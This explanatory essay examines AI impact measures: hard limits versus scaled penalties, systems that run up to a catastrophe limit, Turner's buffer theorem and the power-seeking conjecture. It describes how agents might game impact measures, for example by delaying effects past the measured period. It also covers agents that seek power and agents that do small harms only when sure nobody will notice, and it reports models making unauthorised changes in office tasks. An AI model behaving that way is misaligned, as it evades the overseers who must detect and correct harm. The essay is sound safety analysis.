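# Whether Harm Just Below a Catastrophe Line Matters

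## Limits that forbid only catastrophe, and why a system may run up to them

In research on AI safety, a side effect is a change an AI system makes to the world that its task did not require. The usual example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since going straight ahead is quicker. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that an objective covering only one aspect of the room in effect gives no weight to the rest, so a system that optimises it may cause major disruption for a very small gain on the task. Designers who think of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot could also damage the electrical sockets, the walls and many other things, and nobody can list them all.

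Language models also cause more ordinary side effects when they do office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a benchmark in which 11 models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks once. In a typical trap, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model also comments on the internal ticket for the same incident. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved what the user wanted. The benchmark does not grade harm, so an unauthorised comment counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings.

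### Asking only that the system avoid catastrophe

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much a plan changes the world, or what others can still achieve in it. The crudest version measures how far the environment is from its starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot under such a rule would resist every change, including those that other people make. Better versions compare the world after the plan with the world as it would be if the system had done nothing. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained on the podcast AXRP that her version penalises a plan for putting states out of reach that would have been reachable if the system had done nothing. A robot that breaks a vase is penalised for ruling out every future in which that vase is intact, and it can avoid this penalty by going around the vase.

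In its plain form, this measure is what researchers call value-agnostic, meaning that its definition uses no information about what people want, such as whether anybody likes the vase. Its appeal is that designers would not have to list every bad effect, a list that will have gaps because human values are so complicated. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article on the idea, considers telling a powerful system to paint all cars pink. The system might do it with self-replicating machines that go on replicating after the last car is painted. A designer could easily leave that off a list of forbidden effects, but a general rule against disturbing much would cover it. The hope is that "few side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training, so that designers can do without the list.

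An impact measure is a safeguard in case the objective is wrong. If the designers build it from the same learned model of human values as the objective, one mistake in the model spoils both. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) claims in his essay series *Reframing Impact* that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent from ruining things without any assumption about the agent's objective.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal reason for placing some limit on an agent that maximises a proxy, a stand-in for what people actually want. If the agent is capable enough, it brings about catastrophe unless its designers can supply an astronomical amount of information about their preferences. If they constrain its capabilities enough, it can improve on the status quo even with a poor proxy. An impact measure would constrain the agent's effects rather than its capabilities, but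 the lesson is similar: a flawed objective can be useful if something keeps the system from pursuing it too far.

Krakovna described the impact-measure programme to AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that the system may not do quite what people want, but should at least not turn everything into paperclips. The essay *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* also presents impact penalties as a way to help prevent catastrophe, not as a complete solution to alignment. A measure with this aim need not prevent smaller harms, such as broken vases.

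*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats catastrophe as a matter of degree. It places outcomes on a scale that runs from the value people get if nobody deploys the agent to the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, roughly a world that has lost the benefits of past human activity. An outcome is more catastrophic the closer it is to the second end. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than they would be without the robot, so its performance is detrimental but hardly catastrophic.

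A scale like this has no cutoff, but a rule needs one. Suppose, then, that an outcome becomes a catastrophe at some true level of harm, whether or not anyone knows what that level is. This level is the catastrophe line. The limit is the level the designers set, which the system may not exceed. Any harm below the catastrophe line, however large, is sub-catastrophic harm.

Krakovna doubts that a measure can be both value-agnostic and useful. She cites Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it matters if the water is some special kind, and a measure cannot tell the two cases apart without some information about human preferences. If she is right, designers will have to put some of those preferences into the measure anyway, which makes ignorance of human values a weaker excuse for leaving out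 the smaller harms.

### Two rules for using a measure

Write u(a) for the score that plan a earns on the task, I(a) for its impact, and R for a number the designers choose. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, sets out two basic rules:

- Hard limit: maximise u(a) subject to I(a) ≤ R.
- Scaled penalty: maximise u(a) − I(a)/R.

Under the hard limit, R is a ceiling on impact, and the system breaks ties by choosing the plan with the lower impact. Under the scaled penalty, R is the amount of impact the system will accept for one more unit of score. Both rules become more permissive as R grows. When R is small enough the system does nothing, and when R is large enough it behaves like an unrestricted maximiser.

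TurnTrout illustrates the exchange rate with odd jobs, using hours in place of impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. The round adds $25 for three more hours, so under the scaled penalty it is the better choice only if an hour of the worker's time is worth less than about $8.33. Under a hard limit of four hours, the round is the better choice however much the worker values free time, because hours within the limit carry no penalty.

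Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, earlier wrote the scaled penalty as U = u − μR. In the notation above, their penalty R is I and their weight μ is 1/R, so the formula becomes U = u − I/R. They measure impact against the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. They also want u to have an upper bound that the system can approach without much difficulty, since otherwise a large enough gain in u could outweigh any amount of impact.

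Choosing the number is hard. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight so heavy that the AI does nothing, then reducing it step by step. They warn that a million harmless steps could be followed by one that skips the useful range and enters the dangerous one. However, TurnTrout gives conditions under which reasonable plans appear well before catastrophic ones as R rises.

One of their proposals is to track millions or even billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Together these define a box that the AI must stay inside, which they hope lies entirely within the safe zone. If the box is a hard limit, nothing keeps the AI near the middle.

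### Four plans and a limit of 100

Suppose a system can choose among four plans. The catastrophe line and the limit are both at 100 units of harm, and the impact measure returns exactly the harm each plan does.

| Plan | Output (u) | Harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 70 | 30 | Yes |
| C | 90 | 95 | Yes |
| D | 100 | 400 | No |

The hard limit removes D. Of the three plans left, C has the highest output, so the system chooses C and does 95 units of harm, five short of a catastrophe. Going from B to C adds 20 units of output and 65 of harm, but the rule counts only the output. The system would choose C even if its output were only 71. The scaled penalty also counts the added harm, so it can select a different plan, depending on how the designers scale output. The hard limit does not reward harm, though. If there were a fifth plan with output 90 and harm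 40, the system would choose it over C, because ties go to the plan with lower impact.

Choosing C is an example of running up to the limit, which means choosing plans whose impact is close to the most the rule allows. This typically happens when more output tends to bring more harm. The gentle plans then produce little, the most productive ones exceed the limit, and the best permitted plan is usually just under it. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a sharper version for systems that learn by trial and error under a budget for some cost. When the budget is what limits the reward, the best permitted policy uses all of it, because a system with budget left could make a small adjustment that raises both reward and cost and still stay within bounds. C stops at 95 because the system has only four separate plans to choose from and can't make small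 adjustments.

The best plan can also lie well inside the limit. If D did only 20 units of harm, the system would choose D for its output and the limit would have no effect. If C did not exist, the system would settle on B, with 70 units of allowance unused. Sometimes harm adds no output. In the office benchmark, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. The extra changes look more like carelessness than a means to success, and they would add little if those tasks were optimised harder. In the vase example, by contrast, the detour takes a second or two, so a robot that optimises for speed has a reason to go straight through.

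### Actual harm, expected harm and measured impact

The four-plan example doesn't distinguish between actual harm, expected harm and measured impact. Actual harm is the damage that occurs. Expected harm is the average harm across a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Measured impact is the number that the impact measure returns. Designers would presumably like to limit actual harm, but nobody knows it in advance when a plan's results are uncertain, so in practice they usually limit one of the other two.

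Constrained reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems under such budgets, commonly limits expected harm. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, adopts a formulation in which the system maximises expected reward while keeping expected cumulative cost at or below a threshold. A single outcome can therefore exceed the threshold even when the average does not. Suppose the system in the example chooses its plan by a lottery with 61 equally likely tickets, 60 for C and one for D. Expected harm is exactly 100, which the rule permits. Expected output is 90.2, slightly more than the 90 from C alone and the most that any permitted mixture of the four plans can achieve. The system therefore chooses the lottery, which has a 1 in 61 chance of causing the catastrophe.

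An impact measure can overstate or understate harm. A cure for cancer would, according to Arbital, lower hospital incomes and raise the world's population, but hardly anyone would count those large changes against it. Empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its surroundings, can understate harm. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that cuts the power to a million houses. The button adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme is further complicated because the AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates.

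We can set these gaps aside for now and assume that each plan does exactly the harm in the table, that the measure returns that figure, and that the designers know where the catastrophe line is. They have put the limit exactly on the line, with no margin, which is the distance between a limit and the best estimate of the line above it. Under these generous assumptions, the rule works perfectly, because the system chooses C and no catastrophe can follow. But the system could have chosen B, which has 78% of C's output and does less than a third of its harm. Is anything wrong with the system running up to the limit?

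## The case that harm below a conservative limit is acceptable

One answer is that nothing is wrong. The designers wanted a rule that prevents catastrophe, and they set the limit no higher than the catastrophe line. The system stayed within that limit, so the damage it did was not a catastrophe. On this view, a system that runs up to the limit is no more alarming than a lorry that weighs exactly what the sign on a bridge allows, because engineers expect full loads when they choose the limit. If 95 units of harm are too many, the designers should have set a lower limit.

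The case for accepting harm below the limit is more persuasive if the limit is one safeguard among several. Courts, insurers and regulators already deal with much of the damage that occurs, and designers can switch a system off and correct its objective. These remedies fail if an outcome leaves nobody able to carry them out. So it makes sense to build one blunt, dependable rule against that outcome and handle lesser harms by other means. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* says that some critics of impact penalties may be faulting them for not doing something they were never meant to do.

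Designers who wanted the rule to cover lesser harms would have to decide how much each one matters. That requires the knowledge of human values that they could not write down in the first place. Harm below the limit should also be compared with the alternatives. With no limit, the system in the four-plan example would choose D and cause 400 units of harm, and if nobody ran the system, there would be no output.

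In a 2018 essay, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner (TurnTrout) wrote that with a safe impact measure, even very intelligent agents with the wrong goals may do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". He doesn't claim there that the small things are harmless or that people should put up with them.

### Six premises

The step from "below the line" to "not a catastrophe" is true by definition. But the designers don't set the harm itself. They set a number for the system to stay under, and it takes six premises to get from that number to the conclusion that the remaining harm is acceptable:

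1. The limit is at or below the catastrophe line.
2. The measure reads harm correctly, even when a capable system searches for plans that score low on it.
3. The limit applies to every outcome that might occur, and not just to the average.
4. The limit covers the total harm, and not each act separately.
5. Harm at the limit is tolerable.
6. Enough useful work fits beneath the limit.

If the first four hold, the system's actions can't add up to a catastrophe. They are hard to satisfy, as Turner's own proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), illustrates. AUP scores an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could do after acting and after waiting, then adds up the sizes of the differences. Making one paperclip barely changes those abilities, but turning the planet into paperclips scores very high because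 it uses up energy that can't be recovered.

Turner lists several ways an agent might keep this score low and still have a large effect, such as delaying the effect until after the period the measure covers. A limit on the score would then no longer limit the harm. The score also depends on what the agent expects to happen, so a plan can have a modest expected impact and a small chance of an enormous one, like the lottery over C and D.

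Repeated acts cause a different problem. In one of Turner's examples, an agent would never plan to press a certain button more than five times, because the penalties for a longer series would outweigh the gain. But if each new plan ignores past penalties, an unlucky agent could go on pressing the button indefinitely. Turner fixes this by carrying past penalties forward until the end of a fixed period, when the count starts again. This caps the total within one period, but not over many periods or over many agents that each have their own budget.

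The last two premises concern what people want, and the other four could all hold without them. Harm of 95 units isn't necessarily tolerable just because catastrophe begins at 100. A limit that permits nothing useful won't last long, because designers will raise it or use another system. Krakovna's doubt about value-agnostic measures concerns this premise. On AXRP, she credited that doubt to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

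### Three meanings of "conservative"

People who defend the reply usually add that the limit must be conservative. "Conservative" can mean at least three things, and each meaning supports different premises.

A conservative limit can be one that leaves a margin for error. Suppose the designers' best estimate of the catastrophe line is 100, but they think it could be as low as 60. They might set the limit at 50, and the system would choose B, with 30 units of harm. As long as the margin is larger than the error in the estimate, the limit is below the true line. A margin can also make up for a modest fault in the measure of harm. If the line really were at 100 and the measure always showed at least half of the true harm, a limit of 50 would still exclude every catastrophe. But a system that searches for plans whose harm is understated may find a fault too large for any margin the designers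 left. The margin also has no bearing on whether 50 units of harm are tolerable, because the designers based it on how wrong they might be about the catastrophe line.

A second kind of conservative limit is one so low that people would tolerate the harm even if the system used the whole allowance. If they would tolerate 10 units, the limit is set at 10, and the system chooses A, which does 5. This secures the tolerability premise directly and puts the limit below the catastrophe line, because nobody would call a harm both tolerable and catastrophic. But output falls from B's 70 to A's 40, and for some tasks 40 may be useless. The designers also need to know how bad 10 units would be for people, because a value-agnostic measure gives a number, such as the change in an agent's abilities, that somebody has to translate into harm.

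The third meaning is a cautious procedure in which designers start with a limit near zero, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the system is useful. Turner recommends this in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. With a hard limit, the designers in the example would find A at a limit of 5 and B at 30. If an output of 70 is enough, they stop there and never reach C at 95. They don't have to know where the catastrophe line is, only that a useful plan appears at a lower limit than a catastrophic one. They can also see how the system behaves while its limit is low. Turner writes that an unaligned agent with a high limit might pretend to have a low impact, whereas with a low limit it would do the best it could within that limit.

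However, the procedure depends on designers stopping at the first useful plan. Turner reports a warning from Abram, a fellow researcher, that the procedure is "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning". Turner accepts the point, and adds that he sees no value-free way to find the lowest level of impact that is both workable and safe. Even if designers do stop, the first useful plan may do a lot of damage.

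| Premise | Margin for error | Tolerably low limit | Start near zero, rise slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at or below the line | Yes, if the margin exceeds the error | Yes | If useful plans come well before catastrophic ones |
| Measure reads harm correctly | Absorbs modest errors | Absorbs modest errors | May reveal errors while stakes are low |
| Limit applies to every outcome | No | No | No |
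| Limit covers the total | No | No | No |
| Harm at the limit is tolerable | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| Enough useful work fits | Depends on the margin | Hardest to satisfy | Yes, if a useful plan comes before the stopping point |

Designers can combine the three methods by taking the most harm people would tolerate as a ceiling, subtracting a margin, then raising R from near zero and stopping early. I(a) ≤ R would still be a poor guarantee if I(a) were an average, or if the limit reset every day. Lowering R reduces both problems, but solving them requires a different kind of rule.

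### Harm that people can recover from

Setting the limit very low is one way to make harm at the limit tolerable. In a 2018 online discussion with Shah about what impact measures should achieve, Turner gave another reason to tolerate such harm. Shah wanted a measure to rule out every extinction scenario and still allow most of what people use AI for, but he doubted that any measure could do both without information about human values. He pointed out that if people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human Go players, would have been a catastrophe.

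Turner answered that an agent could beat people at games and still leave them able to beat it, for example by switching it off. He argued that actual catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and more benign events don't. He thought the measure had worked if people could recover from the bad things an agent did.

On this view, the catastrophe line marks the point where people lose the power to repair what the system has damaged, along with whatever they would have done with that power later. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner added that much of what people care about seems roughly additive over time and space, so a bad event in one place doesn't stop people from making things better in another. If that is right, a world that has suffered 95 units of harm but can still recover is in a very different position from one that can't, even if the two differ by only a few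 units on the measure.

Turner was defending a view about what an impact measure is for, which is weaker than the view that recoverable harm is acceptable. Shah asked him whether a low-impact agent could break a vase, given that people can buy another. Turner said this would be reasonable if breaking vases were the agent's goal, but otherwise a slight penalty should lead it to go around the vase. Wei Dai, another participant, raised a harder case, in which an AI causes extreme suffering as part of an extortion scheme. Turner thought an agent under AUP was unlikely to choose such a plan, but he called protection against temporary harms a bonus and not the primary focus of a measure. Wei Dai objected that temporary harms are side effects too, and that people usually want impact measures to prevent side effects.

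People also have to notice damage before they can repair it. AUP gives an agent a reason to avoid actions that would change the chance of people switching it off. *Towards a New Impact Measure* therefore predicts that an agent will do small bad things only if it is practically sure that nobody will find out. If Turner is right, small harms should be rare, but those that do occur will be the ones people are least likely to discover and repair.

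### Turner's buffer theorem

The cautious procedure works only if useful plans appear well before catastrophic ones as R rises. TurnTrout proves a condition under which they do for the scaled penalty, where the system maximises u(a) − I(a)/R. Scores run from 0 to 1, doing nothing has zero impact, and the designers call a plan satisfactory if its score falls in a certain range. The unit of impact is set so that satisfactory plans have an impact of at most 1, ignoring any plan that another plan outscores with no more impact. Suppose that every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10 and that the satisfactory range covers 0.3 of the scale.

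The argument then goes as follows:

1. If one plan has a higher score and more impact than another, it becomes the better choice once R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra score.
2. Compared with doing nothing, a catastrophe adds at least 10 units of impact and at most 1 unit of score. It can't be the best plan until R reaches 10/1 = 10.
3. Compared with any plan that falls short of satisfactory, a plan at the top of the satisfactory range adds at least 0.3 to the score and at most 1 unit of impact. By R = 1/0.3, or about 3.33, it has overtaken all of them.
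4. The two bounds differ by a factor of 10/3.33 = 3.

TurnTrout calls a set of plans α-buffered if this factor is at least 1 + α, so a factor of 3 makes the set 2-buffered. The designers need a lower bound on how much more impact catastrophes have, and an idea of how high plans they would be happy with can score. They don't need to list every plan or know how badly the objective overrates a particular catastrophe.

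A tighter version of the theorem compares the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan rather than with doing nothing. Suppose the worst satisfactory plan scores 0.4. A catastrophe can then add at most 0.6 to the score, and it adds at least 9 units of impact, so it can't be best until R reaches 9/0.6 = 15. Dividing by 3.33 gives a factor of 4.5. TurnTrout calls this "4.5-buffering", but the essay defines an α-buffer by a factor of 1 + α, so this is a 3.5-buffer. The answer to one of the essay's exercises applies the definition correctly, using a factor of 3.6 for a 2.6-buffer.

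The four plans from earlier show what the theorem adds. Divide their outputs by 100 to get scores between 0 and 1, and count A and B as satisfactory. The satisfactory range again covers 0.3, satisfactory plans do at most 30 units of harm, and the only catastrophe does 400. The theorem guarantees that A or B has overtaken doing nothing by R = 30/0.3 = 100 and that D can't be best before R = 400, which is a factor of 4 and so a 3-buffer. These are the exact values:

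| Plan | Score | Harm | R at which it becomes the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 5 | 12.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 30 | 83.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 95 | 325 |
| D | 1.0 | 400 | 3,050 |

If the designers start at R = 100, the system chooses B. It would still choose B if they tripled R, because C doesn't become the best plan until R reaches 325. D becomes the best plan only at 3,050, more than nine times that value. The theorem's bounds are conservative because they use little information about the plans.

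The original argument is that harm stays below the line "by construction", but it could be just below. The case for acceptance is stronger if designers raise R gradually and stop at the first satisfactory plan, because under TurnTrout's assumptions that plan has at most a tenth of the impact of the smallest catastrophe. Whether that is tolerable depends on the catastrophe. If the smallest one would kill a million people and impact is proportional to deaths, the plan could still kill 100,000.

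The buffer also shrinks quickly if the designers count only a narrow range of the scale as satisfactory. If that range covers only 0.1 of the scale, the factor in the simple version is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which guarantees no buffer. The tighter version still gives a factor of 9 × 0.1/0.6 = 1.5, which is a 0.5-buffer.

Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, preferred a hard limit. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which a scaled penalty would allow. TurnTrout replied that utility in the theorem can't exceed 1, so this case can't arise. The buffer is simpler with a hard limit because it depends only on the ratio of impacts, so allowing a catastrophe with ten times the impact of a satisfactory plan takes a limit ten times as high. TurnTrout still favours the scaled penalty, partly because it tends to make the buffer larger. In the example, a hard limit must be about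 13 times as high to allow D as to allow B, while under the scaled penalty R must be about 37 times as high.

### The buffer needs a safe place to start

A buffer constrains the ratio between two values of R but not their size. TurnTrout illustrates this with an exercise in which a team has proved that its plans are 1-buffered, so catastrophes need at least twice the R that satisfactory plans do. The team intends to start at R = 1 and increase it modestly. If satisfactory plans appear at R = 0.001 and catastrophes at 0.002, the first run may be a catastrophe.

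The remedy is to start from something that is certainly small. TurnTrout suggests setting R to the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it by that amount each time. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes how an agent could obtain this unit by estimating the impact of switching on a device, built by the designers, that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. In case that estimate is unusually large, the designers can take the smallest non-zero impact among, say, 50 similar actions. The unit should be at most the impact of making a paperclip, since too small a unit only makes the agent more timid. The agent also incurs a penalty for any action it expects to make the unit larger.

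Raising R one paperclip at a time could take a very long time. With a buffer factor of 3, however, the designers could double R at each step without jumping over the gap. If R is still below the value by which satisfactory plans must have appeared, doubling it gives less than twice that value, and catastrophes require at least three times that value. Thirty doublings take R from one paperclip to about a billion. If the gap exists, this answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that a million harmless steps might precede one that skips the useful range.

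### Why the gap might be wide

The theorem assumes the tenfold difference in impact. Turner's main reason for expecting a wide gap is his catastrophic convergence conjecture, from *Reframing Impact*. It holds that if an agent's goal is not aligned with what people want, the best way to pursue that goal tends to cause a catastrophe, because the agent has an incentive to seek power. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For example, a paperclip maximiser can make more paperclips if it controls the resources that people need, even though it has no wish to hurt anyone.

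Turner rests the conjecture on two claims. The first is that as long as people still control the future, their long-term prospects of getting what they want are reasonably good, so no catastrophe has happened. The second is that agents realistically have a reason to take that control away only if it helps them gain power for their own goals. If both are true, an agent that gains little power should have little reason to cause a catastrophe. Making some paperclips takes far less power than taking over the world, so the two plans should score very differently on a measure that tracks power.

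Turner allows for exceptions by saying that unaligned goals "tend to" work this way. An agent could value harm for its own sake, or it could mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war without seeking power. The conjecture also doesn't establish how much more power catastrophes require than reasonable plans do. Turner concludes that gradually relaxing the penalty avoids catastrophe *if* catastrophes require, for instance, ten times as much.

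There may also be a lot of harm inside the gap. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, splits a well-known argument for existential risk from AI into separate premises, including that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, that the problem will scale until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. A system could satisfy the first of these premises without the others, for example by taking over a company or a region's water supply and stopping there. The wider the gap before a true catastrophe, the more room there is for outcomes like these.

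Turner also framed the conjecture around a single capable AI, leaving aside what happens when many people deploy similar ones. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* includes the objection that things could go badly wrong gradually, as in slow environmental disasters. The objector thinks low impact is mainly useful in a world that has already agreed not to transform itself with AI and fears doing so by accident, and thinks that situation is unlikely.

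At the end of *Reframing Impact*, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it was true, he gave an idealised version of AUP an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe, so the chance of both was about 60%. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists.

Turner has since become more doubtful about the theory behind the conjecture. His essay on the conjecture now opens with a warning that the essay treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he considers a serious misconception about how training works. In October 2024 he wrote that his papers on power-seeking made the same mistake, and that he sometimes fantasised about retracting one of them so it would stop misleading people. The papers prove results about optimal policies, which he no longer considers a practical guide to what reinforcement learning will produce.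 He hasn't withdrawn the buffer theorem, and these doubts don't affect its proof, but they make it harder to argue from the conjecture that a real system's useful plans and catastrophic plans will be ten times apart.

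## The case that large damage below the line matters in itself

Calling an outcome "not a catastrophe" places it below a line but doesn't tell us how bad it is. A factory fire that kills forty workers is not a catastrophe for humanity, but nobody would call it acceptable for that reason. People who object to sub-catastrophic harm can therefore accept that the designers put the limit in the right place, that the measure is accurate, and that the limit covers every outcome and the total, while still denying that harm at the limit is tolerable.

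They can also agree that preventing catastrophe matters more than anything else. In the four-plan example, plans B and C both stay below the line, so the importance of avoiding catastrophe is no reason to prefer C. C's 20 extra units of output might justify its 65 extra units of harm if the output were a vaccine and the harm were mostly inconvenience. But under the hard limit, the system chooses C whatever the output and harm are.

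### Harms of 99 and 101

A more general form of the objection rests on continuity, the principle that a small change in harm makes only a small change in how bad an outcome is. Suppose one plan does 99 units of harm and another does 101, with the line and the limit both at 100. By continuity, the two are almost equally bad, but a hard limit permits the first without penalty and forbids the second, however much the second would produce. A plan that does no harm is far better than the plan that does 99, but the rule permits both and ranks them by output, using harm only to break ties. If badness is proportional to harm, the gap between 0 and 99 is almost fifty times the gap between 99 and 101, yet only the smaller gap affects what the rule permits.

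A defender can answer that the catastrophe line is not arbitrary. If it marks the loss of people's power to recover, as Turner holds, crossing it may add a large extra amount of badness, J. The difference in badness between 99 and 101 is then 2 + J, and designers are right to treat 100 as special. This answers the complaint about 99 and 101, but the difference between 0 and 99 is as large as before. Badness can rise steadily below the line and also jump at it, and a hard limit reflects only the jump.

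Designers could respect both by forbidding everything above the line and penalizing each unit of harm below it. In the example, D is still forbidden, and the system ranks B above C once the penalty exceeds 20/65, or about 0.31 units of output per unit of harm. Someone has to set the penalty, which takes some knowledge of what people value.

### A safeguard is not a theory of value

The best reply to the continuity argument is that the rule does not track how bad a harm is and does not have to. A household circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is high enough to start a fire, typically at 16 or 20 amps, but a tenth of an amp through the chest can kill a person. This does not make the breaker defective, or mean that the electrician who fitted it thinks electrocution is unimportant. Electricians guard against electrocution with a second device, which cuts the power when a few hundredths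 of an amp leak to earth.

A hard limit on impact could work like the breaker, while the law, correction by operators and ordinary training cover the lesser harms. Its designers would not be claiming that 95 units of harm are fine.

But the reply holds only where the other means exist and work on the harm in question. A system with only a limit on impact is still dangerous, as is a house with only a breaker. Correction works only if somebody notices the damage, traces it to the system and acts before it is complete. Turner predicts that a low-impact agent will do small bad things only when it is practically sure that nobody will find out, and correction misses those harms.

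Liability law also has gaps. Compensation can pay to replace a burned warehouse but can't bring back the people who died inside. Liability also gives defendants no further reason to be careful once the damage exceeds what they own. A company worth $10 million loses the same $10 million whether its system does $20 million of damage or $900 million.

If ordinary training had taught the system how much people mind a certain harm, its objective would already count that harm, and the system would cause it up to the limit only when the output was worth the damage. Designers add an impact measure because they suspect that training left something out. When the objective omits a harm, the system will cause that harm up to the limit, and training has already failed to prevent it. This doesn't defeat the reply, since law or correction may still work, but a defender can't cite training as a backup without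 some evidence that it covered the harm at issue.

### A legal line at 50 people or $1 billion

Harm can be large and still fall below a legal threshold for catastrophe. *California SB 53* (2025), a law about developers of the most powerful AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a list, the first item of which is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing weapons such as chemical weapons.

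An incident that killed exactly 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would fall short of both thresholds, because each requires "more than" that amount. So would an attack on a hospital network that killed 45 patients and wrecked $900 million of equipment. Counts of deaths and property damage barely capture some serious harms, such as the publication of ten million people's medical records. The law firm Goodwin's note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

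Legislators also moved the line while drafting the bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version set it at more than 100 people. An incident that killed 75 people would have been below that line but is above the final one, though it would be equally bad for those 75 people under both versions.

SB 53 does not permit harms below its catastrophe threshold, such as killing 45 people. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill requires developers to disclose whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but prescribes no particular standards for those disclosures. The statute is a good example of the reply, because legislators wrote it for the worst cases and left smaller harms to criminal, negligence and privacy law. But if designers copy its numbers into a system as a hard limit, the system will treat a plan that kills 50 people as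 no worse than one that kills nobody, and will choose it if it produces slightly more output.

### How much harm lies below a line

One way to judge whether lesser harms matter is to estimate their share of all expected harm. That share depends on how event sizes are distributed. When many events are small and a few are enormous, statisticians often describe their sizes with a Pareto distribution. The chance that an event is larger than x is then (m/x)^a, where m is the minimum size and a is an exponent. A smaller exponent makes huge events more common.

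When a is greater than 1, the average size is finite and equals am/(a − 1). To find how much of that average comes from events smaller than some line L, multiply each size by its probability density and add up from m to L:

∫ x · a·m^a·x^(−a−1) dx = [am/(a − 1)] · [1 − (L/m)^(1−a)]

Dividing by the average leaves the share of expected harm below the line:

share below L = 1 − (L/m)^(1−a)

Suppose the line is 10,000 times the damage done by the smallest event counted. With SB 53's $1 billion line, that means counting every event that does at least $100,000 of damage.

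| Exponent a | Events above the line | Share of expected harm below the line | Share from events between a tenth of the line and the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 63,000 | 84% | 9% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 25,000 | 60% | 10% |
| 1.05 | 1 in 16,000 | 37% | 8% |

With an exponent of 1.5, a rule that stopped every catastrophe would prevent 1% of the expected harm. With an exponent of 1.1, it would prevent about 40%. Below roughly 1.075, more than half of the expected harm comes from catastrophes. At 1 or less, the expected harm is infinite, and events below any finite line contribute a negligible part of it.

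Nobody knows the right exponent for damage by advanced AI, and the share of harm below the line also depends on the smallest event the analyst counts. If the line is only 100 times the smallest event, the 60% in the table falls to 37%. The calculation also treats every unit of harm as equally bad. Someone might instead count a unit of harm above the line as a hundred times as bad, because a catastrophe also destroys much that would have come later. Catastrophes would then account for half of the total even at an exponent of 1.5.

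The last column weakens the objectors' case because it shows that most of the harm below the line comes from events far below it. Events between a tenth of the line and the line itself account for 10% or less of the total. If AI accidents followed this pattern, that would be a reason to worry about ordinary accidents, but only a weak reason to worry about damage just short of catastrophe.

### When the system chooses the size of the harm

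A Pareto distribution may describe accidents whose size nobody chooses. But when a system optimises under a hard limit on harm, and more output brings more harm, its plans cluster just below the limit. This makes events of that size, which were previously rare, more common.

With an exponent of 1.5, a smallest event of 1 unit and a line at 10,000 units, the average event does 3 units of harm, and only about 0.03 of those units come from events above the line. If one event in a thousand is replaced with a plan that stops just short of the line and does 9,500 units of harm, the average rises to about 12.5 units. The share of harm from events between 1,000 and 10,000 units rises from 2% to about three quarters.

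A record of past accidents is therefore a poor guide to the harm such a system will do. An insurer who relied on it would conclude that near-catastrophes hardly matter, and would be wrong once the system was running. But this compares the system with a world that has accidents and no maximiser. Without the limit, some of the same system's plans might have gone far beyond 10,000 units, in which case the limit worked as intended by holding them at 9,500.

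### Deaths below the air-quality standard

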